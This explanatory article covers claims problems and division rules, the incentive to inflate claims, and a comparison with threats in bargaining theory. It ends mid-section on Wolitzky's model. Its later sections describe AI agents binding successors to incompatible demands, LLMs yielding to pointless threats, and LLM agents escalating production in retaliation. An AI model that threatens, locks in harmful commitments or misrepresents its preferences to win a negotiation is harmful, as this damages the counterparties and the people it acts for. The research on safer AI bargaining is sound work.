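# Inflated claims in negotiated division, and how they compare with threats

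## How claims decide a division, and why claimants exaggerate

Claim inflation is the practice of claiming more than one has a right to when several parties divide a fixed amount according to their claims. In the standard example, a firm goes bankrupt owing more than its remaining assets, each creditor states a sum, and a court divides the assets among them. Heirs face the same problem when a will promises more than the estate contains. Economists call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, and have applied the same mathematics to taxes and to the cost of public projects. Thomson's (2014) survey of the field, *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates the formal study of these problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, though some of the cases O'Neill collected go back to antiquity.

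In this model, the *estate*, written E, is the fixed amount to divide. Each party has an *entitlement*, the amount it truly has a right to, and makes a *claim*, the amount it says it has a right to. The claims add up to at least E (otherwise there would be enough for everybody). A *division rule* is a formula that turns the estate and the claims into awards. Thomson requires that no award be negative, that no award exceed the claim behind it, and that the awards add up to exactly the estate.

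The entitlement is not among the inputs. A division rule works on the claims alone, and the whole problem of exaggeration follows from that.

Suppose an estate of 120 must be divided between A, who is entitled to 60, and B, who is entitled to 120. For now, both claim exactly their entitlements. Their claims total 180, which leaves a shortfall of 60, and the rules differ over who bears it.

### Four rules

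Let A claim x and B claim y. Under the *proportional rule* each claimant receives the same fraction of its claim:

A receives E × x / (x + y)

With more claimants, the denominator is the sum of all the claims. In the example the fraction is 120/180, or two thirds, so A receives 40 and B receives 80. Creditors know this as a settlement of so many cents on the dollar. It is the rule most used in practice, according to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026).

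*Constrained equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than its claim:

A receives min(x, λ) and B receives min(y, λ)

Here λ is whatever number makes the awards add up to E. Malkevitch (2005), in *Resolving Bankruptcy Claims*, pictures each claim as a tank of that size and the estate as fluid that runs into all the tanks at the same rate. Once a tank is full, the remaining fluid flows to the others. If 120 units of fluid run into tanks of 60 and 120, the level reaches 60 in both, so A and B receive 60 each.

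*Constrained equal losses* starts from the shortfall instead. Everyone falls short of its claim by the same amount, but nobody receives less than zero:

A receives max(x − λ, 0) and B receives max(y − λ, 0)

Again, λ is set so that the awards add up to the amount available. The shortfall is 60, so each party loses 30, which leaves A with 30 and B with 90. The floor at zero ensures that no claimant has to pay into the settlement. In Malkevitch's example, an estate of 210 faces claims of 300 and 60, and equal losses of 75 would leave the smaller creditor owing 15. With the floor, the smaller creditor gets nothing and the larger one gets all 210.

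The *contested garment rule* is for two claimants. Each first receives what the other does not claim, and they split the rest equally. A claims only 60 of the 120, so it concedes the other 60 to B. B claims the lot and concedes nothing. The two then split the contested 60, and the result is again 30 for A and 90 for B. As a formula:

A receives (E + min(x, E) − min(y, E)) / 2

Because of the minimums, any part of a claim that exceeds the estate has no effect. Thomson calls the rule concede-and-divide and credits its modern form to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who also extended it to any number of claimants.

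The last two rules agree here because, for two claimants, both formulas reduce to (E + x − y) / 2 when neither claim exceeds the estate. They can differ when a claim does exceed it. In Malkevitch's example, the contested garment rule awards 180 and 30, while constrained equal losses awards 210 and nothing.

### What A gains by exaggerating

If A claims 120 instead of 60 while B still tells the truth, the two claims are equal. All four rules treat equal claims equally, so each party receives 60. Compared with claiming honestly, A gains 20 under the proportional rule, nothing under constrained equal awards, and 30 under each of the other two. The estate is the same size, so B loses whatever A gains.

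A could go further and claim 240, twice the estate. The table shows what A and B receive, in that order, when the estate is 120 and B claims 120.

| Rule | A claims 60 (the truth) | A claims 120 | A claims 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40 and 80 | 60 and 60 | 80 and 40 |
| Constrained equal awards | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Constrained equal losses | 30 and 90 | 60 and 60 | 120 and 0 |
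| Contested garment | 30 and 90 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |

Under the proportional rule, A can always get a larger share by exaggerating more. A claim of 1,080 would bring A 108 of the 120. Constrained equal losses rewards exaggeration even more, since a claim of 240 already gives A everything. The contested garment rule limits A to 60 because of the minimums in its formula.

One can add that feature to the other rules by reducing any claim larger than the estate to the size of the estate before dividing it. Thomson treats this as a standard operation, and Zumer and colleagues assume a court that refuses claims larger than the estate. With such a cap, a claim of 240 counts as 120, and A gets 60 under every rule. The cap deals with absurd claims, but raising a claim from 60 to 120 is as profitable as before and much more plausible.

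Constrained equal awards mostly doesn't protect against exaggeration, despite its row of 60s. A gains nothing by exaggerating there because its entitlement happens to equal half the estate, which is the most the rule will give it against a claim of 120. If A's entitlement were 40 instead, an honest claim would give A 40 and B 80, but a claim of 60 would give A 60, so each false unit would bring a full unit of award. Zumer and colleagues call the extra award from claiming one more unit the *marginal gain*, which never exceeds 1 under any of these rules. Under the contested garment rule, A's marginal gain in the example is one half until its claim reaches the estate, and zero after that. Under the proportional rule, it shrinks as the claim grows, from about 0.44 at a claim of 60 to 0.25 at a claim of 120, but never reaches zero.

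These ideas are old. The contested garment rule takes its name from a passage in the Mishnah, the legal text on which the Talmud comments, about two people holding one garment. If one says that all of it is his and the other says that half of it is his, the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. If both say "all", they get half each. The running example is this case with a garment worth 120, and the two rulings show that the man who says "half" would double his share by saying "all". The Mishnah does require an oath, but it concerns only the share a man is about to receive. When both say "all", each swears that he owns no less than half. A man who truly owns half can swear to that honestly, even though he exaggerated his claim.

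### Claim monotonicity

None of the four rules offers the obvious remedy, which is to stop rewarding larger claims. By design, all four satisfy *claim monotonicity*: if a party's claim rises and nothing else changes, its award does not fall. Thomson counts this among the requirements that rules in this model meet easily. It is hard to object to when claimants are honest, because without it a creditor who had lent the firm another 10 might receive less as a result.

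When claims can differ from entitlements, the same property means that a higher claim never hurts the claimant and often helps, so claimants who risk nothing by lying have a reason to exaggerate. Zumer and colleagues describe this as an inherent tension between fairness and incentives.

Giving up claim monotonicity would not resolve it, however. Suppose some rule made honesty the best policy for everyone, with no penalties and no costs of claiming. The estate is 120, and B claims 120. If A claims nothing, A receives nothing, since no award exceeds the claim. If A's entitlement really is zero, honesty is A's best policy only if claiming 120 would also bring A nothing. The same argument with the names swapped shows that B's claim of 120 brings nothing when A claims 120. So if both claim 120, neither receives anything, although the rule was supposed to hand out the whole estate.

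One way to remove the incentive to lie is to ignore the claims and split the estate equally. But Malkevitch points out that in his example this gives 105 to a creditor who asked for 60, and it treats a creditor with a large loan exactly like one with a small invoice. Courts usually discourage false claims instead, through demands for evidence, investigations and penalties.

The incentive to exaggerate is, if anything, stronger when the estate covers everyone's true entitlement. Suppose the estate is again 120, and A is entitled to 60 and B to 40, which leaves 20 over. If A claims 80 and B claims 40, the claims add up to 120, and A receives 80 under every rule that pays claims in full when the estate covers them. Zumer and colleagues note that no choice of rule can avoid this, and they restrict their analysis to cases where the true entitlements exceed the estate.

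### Inventing, merging and splitting

Exaggeration inflates a real claim, but a party can also invent a claim with no entitlement behind any part of it. If a stranger joined A and B with an invented claim of 120, the proportional rule would give the stranger 48, reducing A's share from 40 to 24 and B's from 80 to 48.

An existing party can also invent a claimant. Suppose A files its true claim of 60 and has a fictitious third party file another 60. Under the proportional rule, A collects 30 on each claim, for the same total of 60 it would get by claiming 120 in its own name. Under constrained equal awards, each of the three claimants gets 40, so A collects 80. A gained nothing under that rule by exaggerating in its own name, so a rule that resists one kind of manipulation may still be open to another.

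*Splitting* and *merging* do not change the total of the claims, so they are not inflation in the strict sense. A claimant splits when it divides a true claim among several names, real or fictitious. If B files its claim of 120 as two claims of 60, it receives 80 instead of 60 under constrained equal awards, but 80 instead of 90 under constrained equal losses. Claimants merge when they pool their claims into one. Two real creditors with claims of 60 each, facing A with its 60, receive 80 between them under either rule. If they merge, they receive 90 under constrained equal losses but only 60 under constrained equal awards. The proportional rule pays 80 in all these cases, a property important in the theory of merging and splitting.

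Comparing a claim with the loan contract can expose an exaggeration, but it may well not reveal that a claim has been split, because all the debt is real and only the number of creditors is false.

Some claims grow without any manipulation. Thomson observes that a claim often results from an earlier decision, such as how much to lend to a business, and a creditor who lends more is entitled to more. He also describes models that represent an uncertain claim as an interval. When nobody knows the exact entitlement, a claimant who states the top of the range has not clearly lied, and it is hard to tell inflation from optimism.

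### From a court to a negotiation

Most of the classical literature left misreporting out. Thomson's base model treats the claims as known and fixed, and Malkevitch's creditors bring the judge claims that have already been verified. O'Neill considered merging and splitting in 1982, but Zumer and colleagues find that almost all later work takes the claims as given. They suggest that truthfulness got little attention because it seemed to contradict claim monotonicity. Assuming known claims is a reasonable simplification for a court that has the contracts, but much less reasonable for parties who negotiate without a judge and cannot inspect each other's accounts.

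Unlike the court's problem, a negotiation also has a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. *Bargaining problems with claims* (Chun and Thomson, 1992) adds a claims point, which records what each party claims and is not feasible because the claims exceed what there is to share. *Alternative Characterizations of the Proportional Solution for Nonconvex Bargaining Problems with Claims* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2008) defines the proportional solution as the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the claims point. If A and B both get nothing without a deal, the line runs from (0, 0) towards (60, 120), and the last feasible point is (40, 80), which gives the same awards as the proportional rule.

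An inflated claim moves the far end of that line. If A claims 120, the line runs towards (120, 120) and stops at (60, 60). A *threat*, a conditional commitment to make the other party worse off unless it concedes, moves the near end. Suppose that without a deal B would have 30 and A nothing. With honest claims, A then gets 36 and B gets 84. If A can credibly threaten to destroy B's 30 should the talks fail, the line starts from (0, 0) again and A's award rises to 40, even though both claims are still true.

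## The case that inflated claims are a smaller problem than threats

A threat and an inflated claim can bring the same gain to the party that uses them, so the case that threats are the larger problem has to rest on something other than the size of the gain. The obvious candidates are that threats reward people for being able to do harm and that people sometimes carry them out. The game theory and AI research behind this argument covers threats but not inflated claims, so the comparison has to be drawn from its results and the arithmetic of division rules.

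### How a disagreement point rewards threats

Suppose A and B must agree on how to divide 120 in money, which either can also pay to the other. If they fail to agree, A gets dA and B gets dB. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over these fallbacks. When payoffs are transferable, as money is, each party simply gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds:

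A receives dA + (120 − dA − dB) / 2 = 60 + (dA − dB) / 2

This formula does not include claims or entitlements. If both fallbacks are zero, A and B get 60 each, even if B is entitled to twice as much as A.

Now suppose A can credibly threaten B with a loss of 40 if the talks fail. B's fallback drops to −40, so A gets 80 and B gets 40. If carrying out the threat would also leave A 10 worse off, A's fallback drops to −10, and A still gets 75. In general, A gains half the difference between the harm to B and the harm to itself, so A benefits from any credible threat that would hurt B more than A.

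Claiming 120 instead of 60 under the proportional rule also gains A 20, and a cap at the size of the estate limits the gain to that amount. Even without a cap, A can never get more than the 120. The gain from a threat has no such limit. If A could cost B 200, the formula would give A 160 and B −40, so B would give up the whole estate and pay A another 40.

### Nash's variable threats and the CoCo value

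In these examples the threat was given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to situations in which the parties choose their threats. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) explains how this works with transferable payoffs. Each player first declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two declarations determine the disagreement point. The players then cooperate to maximize their total payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

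Only dA − dB affects the split, so A looks for the threat that makes this difference as large as possible, and B looks for the one that makes it as small as possible. This contest is zero-sum, so it has a definite value δ, the largest difference A can guarantee whatever B does. If the best total is s, A gets (s + δ) / 2 and B gets (s − δ) / 2.

In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, player 1 can cooperate or wreck everything, which leaves both players with nothing. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 chooses either 1 for player 1 and 5 for itself, or 2 for player 1 and 4 for itself. Without bargaining, player 1 would cooperate and player 2 would take the 5. Once player 1 can threaten to wreck everything, δ is zero and they share the total of 6 equally, so player 2 in effect gives up 2 to avoid the wrecking. Kohlberg and Neyman then change the game so that wrecking can reduce player 1's payoff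 by a further 1. Player 1's share falls from 3 to 2.5, still far more than the 1 it would have had without the threat.

The paper also applies the theory to bribery. An official who produces nothing, but can approve or block a large number of equally valuable projects all at once, can expect about a quarter of the projects' value. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% between them. If either one's approval is enough, they get only about 8%, because neither can block anything alone.

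Kalai and Kalai reach the same two-player solution in a different way. They split every game into a team game, in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which one player receives half the difference between the two payoffs and the other loses the same amount. The *CoCo value*, short for cooperative-competitive, is the best result of the team game plus the value of the zero-sum game.

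Their example has two hot-dog vendors, each of whom can go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. They earn the most in total, $680, when the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. An equal split of that total is $340 each, and the zero-sum part is worth $100 to the first vendor, so the CoCo value is $440 for the first and $240 for the second. To reach those amounts, the first vendor pays the second $160 of the $600 earned at the beach.

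This seems a reasonable settlement, and the pseudonymous writer Diffractor accepts it in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. But Diffractor argues that in more complex settings the same rule encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other to influence negotiations. If one party acquires an option that it has no use for but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles it to $500 for leaving the option alone.

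Diffractor's deeper objection is that a party chooses a threat as its fallback only because it expects the other side to give in. The vendors go to the beach because the customers are there, and would go there even with no prospect of a deal. A party that threatens to give up 10 to make its counterpart lose 40 has no such reason, and if negotiations sometimes failed, it would start to wish it had chosen another fallback.

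Such threats can't always be dismissed as hollow, because the party making them can sometimes bind itself to carry them out. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply Nash's reasoning to repeated games in which the players can make contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less problematic there than in Nash's one-off game.

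### What a threat destroys

If a rule rewards threats, the capacity to harm is worth money. By the formula above, A should be willing to pay up to 20 for a way to make B lose 40 that costs nothing to use, although the purchase adds nothing to the 120. B has the same incentive, and both may end up spending on weapons that cancel each other out. A party can inflate its claim without any capacity to harm the other.

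In Nash's model nobody carries out a threat, because both sides can work out the solution and settle on it. But real negotiators make mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in their demands before either learns they are incompatible.

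Suppose B refuses to yield one time in ten, and A then carries out its threat, losing 10 itself and making B lose 40. A gets 75 nine times out of ten and loses 10 the other time, for an average of 66.5. That is more than the 60 it would get without a threat, so A makes the threat. B averages 36.5. Together they average 103 instead of 120, because whenever B refuses, they lose the 120 they could have shared and another 50 in damage. With these numbers, A gains on average by threatening until B refuses almost 18% of the time.

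When A inflates its claim under the proportional rule, A gains 20 and B loses 20, but they still share the whole 120. The only loss is what they spend on making and disputing claims. This depends on having a rule that turns any pair of claims into awards. If A and B insist on incompatible claims and walk away, they lose the 120 and both end up at zero. They would also lose the 120 if B refused to yield to a threat, but they would then end up at −10 and −40.

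Inflated claims are also easier to limit, because the estate provides a natural cap, while threatened harm has no equally natural limit. But the cap is a weak protection, since A still gains 20 under it.

The better protection against inflated claims is that many claims concern something that has already happened. If A says it lent the firm 120 when it lent 60, a contract or bank record may show the true amount. A threat concerns what A would do in circumstances that both sides hope to avoid, and if B yields, nobody finds out whether A meant it. The size of this advantage depends on what share of claims somebody can check.

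### Discounting threats without using claims

Even if these arguments are right, they show only that rewarding inflated claims is better than rewarding threats. A designer who wants to reduce the influence of threats doesn't have to base the division on claims.

Diffractor proposes to count a fallback only if neither party would want to depart from it when talks fail, given what the other does. The parties may coordinate through a shared random signal, which makes the fallback a *correlated equilibrium*. They then split the gain over that fallback equally. If A would lose 10 by harming B, A would rather not do it once talks had failed, so the threat doesn't count and each party gets 60.

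The proposal is less helpful if A loses nothing by harming B. A is then indifferent between harming B and leaving it alone, so both are equilibria, and they lead to different divisions. Diffractor acknowledges that there are generally many possible fallbacks and no principled way to choose among them. A commenter on the post adds that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, to get a better fallback. Agents could also misrepresent their preferences. If A falsely convinces B that it would enjoy doing the damage, the threat affects the division again, and A gains from a false statement about its preferences, much as it would from an inflated claim.

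Reducing the reward for threats means giving up one of the CoCo value's guarantees. Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only solution satisfying five conditions, one of which is that gaining an extra strategy never makes a player worse off. Diffractor picks that condition as the one to abandon, and illustrates why with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, it is sensible for the other driver to swerve. If that car does have a steering wheel, the other driver can reasonably demand that they take turns, so its driver is worse off for being able to steer.

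The condition on strategies resembles claim monotonicity, under which a higher claim never lowers the award. Dropping the condition on strategies allows solutions that reward threats less, but dropping claim monotonicity doesn't make honest claims the best policy. To that extent, the choice of rule can do more about threats than about inflated claims, which weakens the case that threats are the larger problem.

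The *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), a later proposal, is one such solution. Suppose A moves first, and B then does whatever is best for itself unless A pays it to do something else. The most A can gain this way, called A's extractable surplus, is the largest total the two can reach after A's move, minus the most B could get for itself without the payment. B's extractable surplus is the equivalent amount when B moves first. A's ROSE value is half the best possible total, plus half the difference between A's extractable surplus and B's.

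For example, suppose B must choose between two versions of a joint project. One gives A 20 and B 100, and the other gives A 100 and B 20. A's extractable surplus is 120 − 100 = 20, and B's is 120 − 20 = 100, so the ROSE value is 20 for A and 100 for B.

Now suppose A has a device that can destroy 100 of B's payoff without reducing A's. If A uses it regardless of what B does, the best total falls from 120 to 20, and the most B can get for itself falls from 100 to zero. A's extractable surplus is still 20, so A gains nothing from the device. Under the CoCo value, the same device would raise A's payoff by 50, and one ten times as destructive would raise it by 500.

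But A could set the device to go off only if B chooses the version that B prefers. B can then get at most 20 for itself, by choosing the other version, while the best total is still 120. A's extractable surplus rises to 100, and its ROSE value rises from 20 to 60. A more destructive device would gain A nothing more, because the reward now depends on what A gets if B gives in, not on how much B would suffer.

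That is a real improvement, but it has a large exception for conditional threats. These are the main case, since a threat in the ordinary sense is a promise to do harm *unless* the other side concedes. If both parties can make conditional threats freely, the ROSE value gives each the average of what it would get by winning outright and by losing outright. The device in the example gives the same result, with A's 60 halfway between 20 and 100.

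Another approach is to treat a threat as a minimum. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, require an agreement to give every group at least what it could get by breaking away, but they don't subtract that amount before measuring the gains, as one would with a disagreement point. Suppose three parties would each get nothing alone and are about to divide 120 equally. If two of them could get 70 without the third, the agreement stays the same because the equal split already gives them 80 together. Their threat would change the agreement only if they could get more than 80. The model concerns threats to leave, though, which are milder than threats to do damage.

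None of these solutions depends on what the parties are owed. In the original example, a rule that ignores A's threat gives A and B 60 each, although B is entitled to 120 and A to 60. Anyone who finds that unfair will want claims to affect the division, and will then have to deal with inflated ones.

### Reducing the harm when a threat fails

A second reply is to reduce the harm done when threats are carried out, without changing the reward for making them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies one way of doing this. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a person gives to an AI agent so that threats will be aimed at something harmless. In the paper's example, Alice might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care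 just as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

In the running example, B's agent would treat A burning 10 of its own money exactly as it treats A spending 10 to cost B 40. A could still get 75 by threatening, but if B refused, the damage on top of the lost deal would be 10 instead of 50. So a surrogate goal doesn't make it any fairer to pay A for a threat. It makes the threat more like an inflated claim, because the threat still shifts the division but destroys less.

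This works only if the agent responds in the same way to both kinds of threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested that with 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn its own cash. The language model had to decide whether to give in. At first, some models never gave in, and even strong ones often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before running the test.

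They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, to make the model answer a money-burning threat as it would answer the normal one. The third used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the corresponding normal threat, and respond to the translation, so the model making the decision never saw the original. The fourth was the same, except that a fine-tuned model did the translating.

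Fine-tuning brought the responses to the two kinds of threat closest together, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also used 1,216 other scenarios without threats to check whether models would start trying to save burning money. The three-step method changed behaviour by roughly 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and more than 10% for the simple prompt when the model couldn't reason step by step. The researchers favour the three-step method overall.

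These results show that one can give a language model a surrogate goal without much changing the rest of its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that surrogate goals reduce harm. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. More importantly, no agent was choosing what to threaten. A surrogate goal helps only if the threatener believes in it and switches to the harmless threat, and if the target cares equally about both threats, the threatener has no positive reason to switch. To give the threatener one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to yield to normal threats, but then an opponent who didn't notice the surrogate goal would face a different and perhaps more stubborn agent.

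Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk defines as a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Another kind is simulated conflict, in which agents who fail to agree accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In both cases the parties make the same demands as they otherwise would. This makes the arrangements easier to accept, since nobody has to agree on what is fair or give up bargaining power, but it also lets a party with a strong threat keep its advantage.

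DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when self-interested parties would agree to such an improvement. In their example, two AI assistants must choose one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own favourite, they don't meet and both get nothing. To avoid this, they can each submit a program that bargains exactly as before, but accepts the third time if the original demands clash and the other program will do the same.

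Under demanding assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient agreement, which here is 1. They assume that the programs can read each other's code and that each party believes its counterpart won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The example contains no threat to do damage, so renegotiation could also rescue a negotiation that has stalled because both sides inflated their claims.

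Parties may still demand more when they expect a failed negotiation to do little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk likens this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One safeguard is to require an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. But an agent could meet that requirement by demanding 60% in both cases, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that its counterpart wouldn't join. If the counterpart then stays out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely.

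## The case that inflated claims are a larger problem than threats

The case for treating inflated claims as the larger problem is that far more parties can inflate a claim than can make a serious threat, that inflated claims provoke more of the same, and that they can also use up or destroy what the parties came to divide. Much of the case against threats rests on the contrary idea that an inflated claim only moves money from one party to another, whereas a threat may destroy some. Research on contests, rationing and bargaining supports the three claims about inflation separately but doesn't compare the two tactics.

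### Anyone can make a false claim

Under Nash's solution, equally harmful threats cancel out, so threats are mostly useful to whoever is stronger.

Anyone can make an inflated claim, because it takes only a statement. A small supplier can make one against a bank, and so can a stranger with no entitlement at all. Guarding against inflated claims therefore means watching everyone, rather than only the few parties able to carry out a threat.

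When everyone inflates their claims, the effects partly cancel out. If A and B both double their claims and there is no cap, the proportional rule gives them exactly what it did before. But people who stay honest lose when others inflate. If B claims 240 instead of 120 while A sticks to its true claim of 60, A's award falls from 40 to 24. A can then either lie as well or accept the smaller award.

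### How much of the estate the claims can use up

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that theft makes a society poorer even though the stolen money merely changes hands. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) explains that many would-be thieves spend time and money on planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed, when they could have used both to produce something useful. The same reasoning applies to claimants who hire lawyers and experts to win a larger share of a fixed estate.

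A simple model shows how large this waste can be. Suppose n claimants share an estate E under the proportional rule, and each unit claimed costs p to make and support, whether it is true or false. If a claimant claims c and the others claim R in total, the claimant ends up with:

E × c / (c + R) − p × c

Claiming one unit more brings an extra award of E × R / (c + R)², which is the marginal gain that Zumer and colleagues derive for the proportional rule. It pays to go on claiming until this equals p. Since the claimants all face the same problem, look for an equilibrium in which they make the same claim. Then R = (n − 1)c, and the condition becomes:

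E(n − 1) / (n²c) = p, so c = E(n − 1) / (n²p)

Each claimant spends p × c, so all n together spend:

n × p × c = E(n − 1) / n

That is 50% of the estate for two claimants and 80% for five. The table shows the results for an estate of 120 when each unit costs 0.25.

| Claimants | Each claims | Each receives | Each spends | Each keeps | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
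| 5 | 76.8 | 24 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 96 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 108 |

The cost p affects the size of the claims but not the total spending. If a court doubles the paperwork required for each unit claimed, claims shrink by half and the claimants waste just as much in total.

The result holds under two conditions. The claims must add up to more than the estate, which requires p to be less than (n − 1)/n, and no cap on claims may bind. If no claim can exceed the estate, p must be at least (n − 1)/n². For two claimants, p must therefore be between a quarter and a half. At a cost of 0.1 per unit, both would claim the full 120, and more if they were allowed to, but they would spend only 24 between them. If p is between a half and 1, they stop when their claims add up to the estate, because any further unit would cost more than it brings in. They then spend p × E, which is more than half the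 estate. If p is above 1, nobody claims anything.

This is Tullock's contest model in a different setting. His contestants spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Hillman and Long derive the same total for this model, (n − 1)/n of the prize. A division gives each party a guaranteed share instead of a chance at the whole, but the two are worth the same to anyone indifferent to risk.

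Some other contests waste more. If the highest spender always wins and all the contestants value the prize equally, together they spend its whole value on average, even if there are only two. A judge who awarded the entire estate to the best-documented claim would create something close to this.

Real contestants often spend less than these models predict. Tullock noticed that people spent surprisingly little on lobbying compared with the size of the favours governments could hand out. One of his explanations was that lobbying is usually done by groups whose members all share the benefit, so each member is tempted to leave the spending to the others. That explanation is less useful when each creditor claims for itself.

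Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on the language model Gemini Pro play almost exactly this game. Each agent bids for a share of a resource, pays its bid, and receives a share proportional to it. When the researchers told the agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled into the wasteful equilibrium. With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, both bid 0.5 and get half the resource, for a profit of 0.5 each. If both held back and bid 0.1, they would still get half each, but with a profit of 0.9.

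In another version, the agents played ten rounds and did cut their bids together, ending close to the best joint outcome. When one agent had cut its bid to 0.1 while its opponent was still at 0.2, it noticed that its profit had risen from 0.50 to 0.566 despite its smaller share, and it decided to stay at 0.1.

But the prompt contained most of the answer. It stated that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would get the same shares at less cost, and it advised the agents to match low bids and punish high ones. Cooperation also failed in larger groups where agents could see only the total of everyone's actions. Claimants who don't know who else has exaggerated are in much the same position.

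### How one inflated claim leads to another

If A and B can claim any amount without penalty, A can raise its award from 40 to 60 by claiming 120. B can get back to 80 by claiming 240, and A can then get back to 60 by also claiming 240. This can continue forever, since whoever moves next always gains by claiming more.

Costs slow this down. With a cost of 0.25 per unit claimed, B's best reply to a claim of 60 is about 110, and its best reply to a claim of 120 is 120. If A claimed more than 120, B would do better to reduce its claim, because its last units would win less than they cost. So each side has reason to answer a higher claim with a higher one only up to a point, and by then the two are spending half the estate on their claims.

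Businesses face a version of this problem when a supplier can't fill all its orders. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) studies retailers who order more than they want because they expect the supplier to cut their orders. Each has to guess how much the others want and how much they will exaggerate, knowing that the others are making the same guess. Under proportional rationing there may be no equilibrium, and a retailer can then justify any order above its real need.

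Lariviere and Cachon also find a rule that solves the problem. Under uniform allocation, which works like constrained equal awards, there is always exactly one equilibrium, and in it every retailer orders what it wants. But this depends on retailers not wanting unlimited stock. A retailer that orders too much is stuck with goods it can't sell if the supplier has enough to fill the order. A creditor is happy to receive any amount of money, so the same rule doesn't make creditors honest.

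There is some empirical evidence of such escalation. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* analyses 1,370 days of transactions for 3,251 products in a supply chain with one supplier and 73 stores. When the stores expected a shortage, they rushed to build up private stocks at the same time. These runs increased the study's measures of the *bullwhip effect*, the tendency of shipments to vary more than sales to customers, by 6% to 19%. This distortion is real but far smaller than the unlimited escalation that theory allows. The stores also had to find room for whatever they ordered, so this is probably a milder case than a dispute over money.

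Agents can also escalate in retaliation. In a second game, Yao and colleagues had agents choose how much to produce, with everyone's profit falling as total production rose. After two agents had settled on the cooperative level of 3.75 each, the researchers made one jump to 5.625. The other immediately raised its production to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the first agent made a large concession, which suggests that escalation among such agents can be reversed if they can see who did what.

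### When incompatible claims end the talks

In the contest model, a rule turns any set of claims into awards. Two parties negotiating on their own may have no such rule, and incompatible claims can then leave both with nothing.

Economists have usually regarded failures to reach a deal as a puzzle, because two people who know each other's preferences should be able to find a deal that both prefer to no deal. The standard explanations are that the parties don't know each other's preferences, or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, offers another explanation, in which preferences are common knowledge but one party can't see clearly what the other is claiming.

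In Wolitzky's model, a claimant takes an amount x of a pie of size 1. The responder sees only a noisy signal of x, then either accepts or starts a conflict. If the responder accepts, the claimant gets x and the responder gets 1 − x. If there is a conflict, both get zero. The claimant can take more than 1, in which case accepting leaves the responder with less than zero.

In equilibrium, the responder cannot always accept, because the claimant would then take more than the whole pie and the responder would be better off fighting. The claimant also cannot reliably take less than the whole pie, because the responder would then want to accept whatever the signal showed, and the claimant could safely take more.

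There is always an equilibrium in which the responder rejects everything. In any other equilibrium, the claimant takes exactly 1 and the responder, who gets nothing either way, sometimes accepts. In the best of these for the two parties, the responder accepts whenever the signal is below a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that if the claimant took slightly more, the extra risk of conflict would offset the extra amount.

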